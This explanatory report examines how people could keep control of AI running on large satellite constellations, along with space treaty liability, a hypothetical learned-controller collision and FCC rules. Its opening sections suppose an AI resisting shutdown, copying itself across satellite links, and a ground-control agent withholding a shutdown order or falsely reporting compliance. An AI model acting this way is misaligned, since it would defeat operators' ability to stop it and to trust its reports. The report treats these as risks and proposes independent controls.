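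If satellites are linked, an operator who loses the direct connection to one can send it commands through a neighbour, as NASA did with Starling. But the same links could carry copies of a model from one satellite to the next. A method that defeated the shutdown switch on one satellite could also work on every other satellite of the same design.

Even a very reliable shutdown would leave many satellites running. If 99.9 per cent of a million Starmind satellites shut down on command, 1,000 would not. At 250 kW each, they would use 250 MW, as much as a large data centre on the ground. Some of these failures would probably be caused by faults rather than by the AI resisting shutdown, and the operator would have to find out which.

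The danger from the remaining satellites would depend partly on whether they could work together. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that SpaceX's satellites are likely to orbit too far apart to share processing effectively, while ETN describes groups of ten that cooperate closely. Forethought thinks today's links are too slow to train the largest models across many satellites. But each Starmind satellite would have a full rack of chips and could probably run a large model alone. A thousand scattered satellites could therefore run a thousand copies of a model, even if they could not train a better one.

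The hardest fleet to shut down would be one whose ground control is run by AI. Some automation would be unavoidable, because a million satellites would make about 126,000 avoidance manoeuvres a day at the current rate of 46 a year for each newer Starlink. Fixed rules like Starlink's could handle these without giving an AI control of the fleet, but an operator might still use AI agents to assign jobs, investigate faults, write updates and prepare commands.

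The operator's shutdown button might only send a request to such an agent. If the agent went wrong, or shared a flaw with the models in orbit, it could fail to pass the request on, send it to only some of the satellites, or falsely report that all of them had shut down. Staff could not use telemetry to check if it reached them only through the same system. Several of the methods in the first table would then fail together, although they looked separate.

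People would need a way to stop the fleet without going through the agent. This would include a control room with its own computers, access to antennas that the agent could not command, and a signing key kept offline. Staff would have to practise using it on real satellites, because a backup that nobody has used for years may not work in an emergency. Practice would interrupt paying work, but the operator could test a few satellites at a time.

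They would also need independent evidence that the computers were off. A satellite running at 250 kW would need about 300 square metres of radiators at 40 °C to shed its heat, based on Forethought's figures. The radiators would cool after a shutdown, and in principle an infrared telescope or another satellite could detect the change without relying on the fleet's own telemetry. Cold radiators would show that the satellite was no longer running the model at full power, but not that anyone had deleted it.

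## Who is legally bound to keep control

A company that wants to stay in business will usually turn off a dangerous satellite when its government demands it, but the law might not require the company to build a satellite that people can turn off. Treaties make governments responsible for what their companies do in space, but they contain no rules on what onboard software may decide. The closest thing to a mandatory off switch applies only to a satellite's radio, not to its computers or thrusters.

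### What the space treaties require

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basis of space law, and all the major space powers have joined it. Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. It also requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of a company's activities, which governments usually do through licences. The treaty does not define supervision, but the term can hardly mean constant monitoring of every satellite, since many are out of contact for most of each orbit.

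Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a launching state liable for damage that its space object causes to another state that is party to the treaty. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or launch site, so one satellite can have several launching states. Selling the satellite in orbit does not end their liability.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. This means legal authority, which the state keeps even when nobody can command the satellite. Another country would therefore normally need the registering state's consent to tow away a dead satellite or disable a dangerous one.

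Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage its satellite causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody did anything wrong. The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union later agreed to pay C$3 million.

Under the Liability Convention, a launching state is liable for damage to another state's satellite in orbit only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. The convention does not define fault, and no claims commission has ever ruled on what the term means in orbit. Neither the United States nor Russia brought a claim under the convention after Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided in 2009.

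### A learned controller causes a collision

Suppose a Canadian company operates an imaging satellite at 560 km. An Indian rocket launched it, and Canada registered it. An onboard controller trained with machine learning is allowed to fire the thrusters to avoid debris. Ten minutes after the satellite passes out of contact with its ground station, the controller mistakes a harmless object for a threat and changes the satellite's speed by 5 cm per second. One orbit later, before anyone on the ground knows about the manoeuvre, the satellite is about 860 metres from the position the company had published, and it hits a Brazilian satellite.

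Canada is responsible for the company's activity under Article VI, even though software chose the manoeuvre. Canada and India are both launching states, so Brazil could bring its claim against either or both.

Brazil would then have to show fault. The convention refers to the fault of states and persons, so Brazil would have to trace the manoeuvre to something people did or failed to do.

| What the investigation finds | Effect on Brazil's claim |
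|---|---|
| The company tested the controller against false detections, and it did well | Weaker |
| The company skipped those tests to meet a launch date | Stronger |
| The company had turned off a guard that blocked manoeuvres between passes | Much stronger |
| A warning about the Brazilian satellite arrived before the pass, but nobody uploaded it | Stronger |
| The Brazilian satellite had also moved without publishing its new path | Weaker, because its operator may share the blame |

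Canada could argue that nobody could have foreseen this mistake. Brazil could reply that the company knew it could not predict how the controller would behave in unfamiliar conditions, but still let it fire the thrusters when nobody could intervene. Brazil's argument seems stronger, because the company decided when the controller could act and could have required a second sensor to confirm each threat. But if the company had followed every accepted practice, Canada might owe nothing, and the Brazilian operator or its insurer would bear the loss.

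Evidence could be harder to find than a legal theory. The readings that led to the manoeuvre were on the satellite, and the collision destroyed them. JAXA could simulate Hitomi's last half hour because it had the faulty thruster settings on the ground. The Canadian company could rerun its controller only if it had an exact copy of the weights, and it would have to guess at the sensor readings. If the satellite had retrained the controller since the last download, the company would not have the current weights either.

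Governments bring claims under the convention, normally within a year of the damage. If talks fail, either side can ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to that. The Brazilian company could instead sue the Canadian one in a national court.

The convention also leaves out many likely accidents. It does not cover damage that a launching state's object does to that state's own nationals, so American law would govern a collision between satellites of two American companies. Such collisions make up a large share of the possible ones, because nearly two-thirds of active satellites are in the Starlink fleet. If the Brazilian satellite had dodged in time, Brazil might struggle to claim anything, because the convention defines damage as injury, death, or loss of or damage to property. A satellite that forced others to dodge it every week could cost their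 operators a great deal of money without clearly causing damage under the convention.

### The rule closest to an off switch

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, has a treaty called the Radio Regulations. To end interference with other radio users, Rule No. 22.1 requires satellites to carry devices that ensure their radio emissions stop immediately on remote command whenever the regulations require it.

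The United States has its own versions, which the FCC enforces.

| Rule | Who it covers | What must be able to stop | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU No. 22.1 | Satellites of all ITU member states | Radio emissions | Immediately, by telecommand |
| FCC § 25.207 | Commercial satellites | Radio emissions | Battery life, a timer, a ground command or another suitable device |
| FCC § 97.207(b) | Amateur radio satellites | Transmissions | By telecommand, when the FCC orders it |
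| FCC § 100.202(b) | Commercial satellites and ground stations | Radio emissions | The same devices as in § 25.207 |

The text of § 25.207 is the same in GPO's official printing, *§ 25.207 Cessation of emissions* (2014), and CustomsMobile's *§ 25.207*, which reproduces the rules as of January 2026. The amateur rule comes from eCFR's *§ 97.207 Space station*. In July 2026 the FCC adopted a new rulebook for satellites, Part 100, which will replace Part 25 and keeps § 25.207 almost word for word. Part 100 had not taken effect by 3 November, according to Legal 500's *FCC’s Spectrum Abundance Report And Order* (2026), so § 25.207 still applied then.

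The commercial American rule is looser than the ITU's because it lets operators use a timer instead of a command. A timer is the better choice for a satellite that stops responding to commands. Intelsat gave Galaxy 15 a 21-day timer after its recovery, which would have ended the satellite's interference much sooner if it had been installed earlier. But an operator can satisfy the American rule with a ground command alone. The ITU's wording is hard to reconcile with a spacecraft like DART, which could not receive commands.

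None of these rules covers computing or movement. A satellite that stopped transmitting on command would comply even if it kept running an AI model and firing its thrusters. The rules do not cover laser links either, because the ITU defines radio waves as those below 3,000 GHz, and the infrared lasers satellites commonly use to communicate operate at around 200,000 GHz.

This makes the rules a poor fit for Starmind, which would rely mainly on lasers. An order to stop radio emissions would leave the computers running and the lasers connected. If the lasers had already failed, the order would cut off the satellite's telemetry. Operators could still send commands by radio, but they would no longer receive confirmation that the satellite had carried them out.

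A similar rule for computing would be easy to write. A government could require a dead man's switch for the AI computers as a condition of its licences, without waiting for a new treaty.

#### What else American operators must do

The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the order that adopts Part 100, contains several other duties that bear on control:

- Operators must secure satellite commands against unauthorised use. The rule does not name a method, so it leaves open how long an authentication tag should be or whether the satellite should check signatures on new software.
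- They must name someone who is available at all hours and has the authority to make decisions about avoiding collisions.
- They must share predicted paths, including planned manoeuvres, with the US military and at least one other approved tracking service. The FCC encourages an update every eight hours in low Earth orbit.
- When they receive a collision warning, they must take all possible steps to assess and reduce the risk, such as contacting the other operator or changing the satellite's attitude.
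- They must tell the FCC where their command stations are, or give it the contact details of a control centre that is staffed at all hours.

The last duty would help a government take over a control room, because officials would know whom to call or where to go. But these rules all bind the operator, and none requires the satellite to stay within reach. In the invented Canadian case, a person on duty with full authority could not have acted until the satellite's next pass.

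The sharing rule also depends on someone planning a manoeuvre early enough to publish it. A satellite that decides for itself to manoeuvre between ground-station passes may be unable to share its plan in time unless it can send it through a relay. The rule does not make clear whether the FCC would treat such a manoeuvre as a breach or as an unavoidable emergency.

### The conditions on Starmind

The FCC's approval of Starmind on 25 November 2026 (order DA 26-1273) covers backup radio connections and emergency telemetry, tracking and command, according to TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world*. That is narrower than headlines about a million data centres suggest. The FCC's power comes from radio law, and computing on the satellites needs no radio licence.

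IBTimes UK lists the deadlines in the order:

| Date | Satellites that must be operating |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

After meeting the second deadline, SpaceX would have to add about 365 satellites a day for three years to meet the third, not counting replacements. Regulators set such deadlines to stop companies from reserving radio frequencies they will never use. But the deadlines also make it harder to keep control of the satellites, because a company in a hurry has less time to find a flaw in one batch before it launches the next.

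IBTimes UK reports that missing the deadlines would invalidate the approval, but the penalty may be milder. Part 100 uses the same intervals of seven, nine, twelve and fourteen years, and an operator that misses the 10 or 50 per cent deadline loses only the right to launch the remaining satellites. It can keep operating the satellites already in orbit and can replace them.

The approval also has conditions on debris. Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to reject the plan. *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that concerns included collisions, failed disposals and danger to people on the ground. SpaceX promised to release its satellites at lower altitudes and check that they work before raising them. This helps with satellites that fail early, because drag soon removes them, but not with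 one that fails after three years at 1,000 km.

The debris plan accepted so far covers SpaceX's satellites only up to 600 km. Before placing any higher, SpaceX must apply to change its licence and submit a final plan. The hardest disposal question, how to remove a failed satellite from an altitude where drag would take centuries to bring it down, is therefore still unresolved.

Reports to the FCC will give outsiders some view of how satellite constellations behave. Under Part 100, operators must report every six months how many conjunctions they identified, how many led to action, how many satellites they removed from operation, and how many re-entered. SpaceX already files such reports for Starlink. Operators must give totals but not causes, so a satellite disabled by a faulty controller could be counted with one retired early as a precaution. NASA asked for more detail on high-risk events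 and the end of missions, but the FCC decided not to require it for now.

None of the conditions that IBTimes UK, TechRadar and the L.A. Times describe covers onboard AI or a way to shut down the computers. The licence runs for 15 years from when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is operating, which is three times the working life of a satellite built to last five years. SpaceX could therefore change the onboard computers and models several times under the same licence.

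### Five years to come down

International guidelines long recommended that satellites leave low Earth orbit within 25 years of the end of their missions. In 2022 the FCC cut the period to five years for the satellites it licenses, because it judged that leaving them there for decades was no longer sustainable.

The version of the disposal rule in Part 100 applies to satellites meant to burn up in an uncontrolled re-entry. Operators must dispose of them as soon as practicable, and no later than five years after the mission ends. For a satellite that can avoid collisions, the mission ends when it loses that ability.

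Part 100 also adds an exception for "catastrophic failure of satellite components". The exception is understandable, since an operator cannot bring down a satellite that no longer responds, but it makes the rule weakest for satellites that are out of control. A satellite that failed at 500 km would probably come down within five years anyway, but one that failed at 800 km could stay up far longer without its operator breaking the rule.

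The definition of the end of a mission is also a problem when a satellite stops accepting commands but keeps dodging debris by itself. The satellite can still avoid collisions, so on a literal reading its mission has not ended and the five years have not begun. The FCC could reasonably object that the operator has lost this ability even if the satellite has not, but the text does not include that distinction.

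Penalties have been small. In 2023 the FCC issued its first fine over space debris, charging the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving an old geostationary satellite well short of its planned disposal orbit. Removing a satellite costs far more, so a fine of that size gives an operator little reason to do it. The risk of being refused future licences is probably a stronger incentive for a company that wants to keep launching.

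### Proposals in Europe and talks at the UN

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. It would set common rules on collision risk, cybersecurity and environmental impact, including for foreign companies that offer space services in the EU. The Commission wanted the rules to apply from 2030, but the proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

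For AI in orbit, the most useful part of the proposal may be that it can affect companies outside Europe. A European regulator cannot tell an American company how to build its satellites, but it can set conditions for access to European customers. Those conditions could include a tested way to stop the satellite, though the proposal is mainly about safety in orbit and security and was not written as an AI law.

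The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space drafted the five existing space treaties, the last of which dates from 1979. None of them mentions AI. The committee has more than 100 members and works by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. In 2019 it adopted 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities, which encourage operators to share contact details and orbital data and to check for close approaches. The guidelines are voluntary, but a claims commission might use them to judge whether an operator had been careless.

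The UN set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, whose mandate covers AI in general. A binding agreement on AI in orbit would probably take many years, and companies could launch several generations of satellites in that time.

### Is there a legal vacuum?

Sharma, writing in JURIST, doubts that states could shut down or inspect AI in orbit and calls the situation a legal vacuum. The law firm Jones Walker describes gaps in assignment, attribution and auditability. In the Canadian case, these gaps would leave it unclear who had to prevent the collision, whose conduct caused it, and whether anyone could check the controller's decision afterwards.

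The treaties largely settle which state is responsible for a satellite. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty covers a state's space activities as a whole, so Canada is responsible for its company's satellite whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network fires the thruster. If the article covered only decisions made by people, onboard AI would leave a large gap in the treaty.

Responsibility is less clear between companies. An orbital data centre could involve a satellite owner, a firm that supplies the AI model and a customer who runs a job. If the job disrupted the satellite, the same states would still be responsible under the treaties, but the treaties would not determine how the companies should share the cost. Contracts and national courts would have to do that, as they do for accidents on the ground.

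Attribution is a more serious gap because liability for damage in orbit requires fault. States could close much of this gap by agreeing in advance what a careful operator does, such as limiting what a learned controller may do between ground-station passes. They could also drop the fault requirement for manoeuvres that software chooses alone. Victims would then not have to explain a neural network's decision, but the change could discourage automatic collision avoidance, which probably prevents more collisions than it causes.

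Poor auditability makes the other gaps worse, but it is fairly easy to remedy. A regulator could require operators to keep a copy of every model that can command the satellite, and to have the satellite send down a short record of each decision before or soon after it acts. The record for a manoeuvre might need only the time, the size of the push, the objects considered and the version of the model, which would fit in a few hundred bytes. A relay could carry it even when the satellite was far from a ground station.

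The law therefore does assign responsibility, though "vacuum" fits the technical duties better. A government already has the authority to require a shutdown switch, an independent guard or a record of decisions, but the treaties do not make it use that authority. Part 100's duties on control cover commands, orbits and collisions without singling out onboard AI.

### Choosing a lenient country

Shipowners often register their ships in countries with light rules, and a satellite company might try the same. The treaties make this harder than it is at sea, because only a launching state can register a satellite. The country that registers it can also be liable for damage it causes, though that country is unlikely to owe a large sum for a collision in orbit because the claimant would have to prove fault.

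A company can choose which country to set up in and where to buy its launch. In 2021, Rwanda filed plans with the ITU for more than 300,000 satellites, far more than a country of its size could easily supervise. A filing does not reserve a place in orbit, and most satellites in such filings are never launched. But Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would require some state to supervise any that were.

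The company's home country may still have legal power over it. In 2017 the FCC refused to license four tiny satellites from the American startup Swarm because it doubted that radars could track them reliably. Swarm launched them from India anyway in January 2018, and later agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty. The United States could punish the company, but only after the satellites were in orbit.

Countries can also set conditions for foreign satellites that serve their markets. Part 100 applies many of its duties, including having a contact person and sharing orbital data, to foreign operators that communicate with American ground stations. The operator of an orbital data centre could avoid these duties by sending results to a ground station in another country and then to American customers over the ordinary internet.

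The FCC may soon change how it uses market access, for commercial reasons. Its July order noted complaints that other countries hinder American satellite companies, and SatNews' *FCC Moves to Mirror Foreign Satellite Rules Ahead of December Vote* (2026) reports that a vote is due in December. If the FCC copies whatever rules a foreign country applies to American operators, governments might be more reluctant to add safety conditions of their own, because their operators would face the same conditions in the United States.

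The United States licenses most of the world's active satellites and is competing for more, though discussions of lenient states usually focus on small countries. Through its order, the FCC aims to make the country the best place to license a space business, and it describes its approach to applications as "default to yes". It will presume that an application that complies with the rules serves the public interest. Seven kinds of issue can lead to closer review, including foreign ownership, crowded frequencies and requests for exemptions. Onboard software is not one of them, so a company could propose a fleet controlled by a learned model and, if its radio and debris plans met the rules, face no special questions about how to turn it off.
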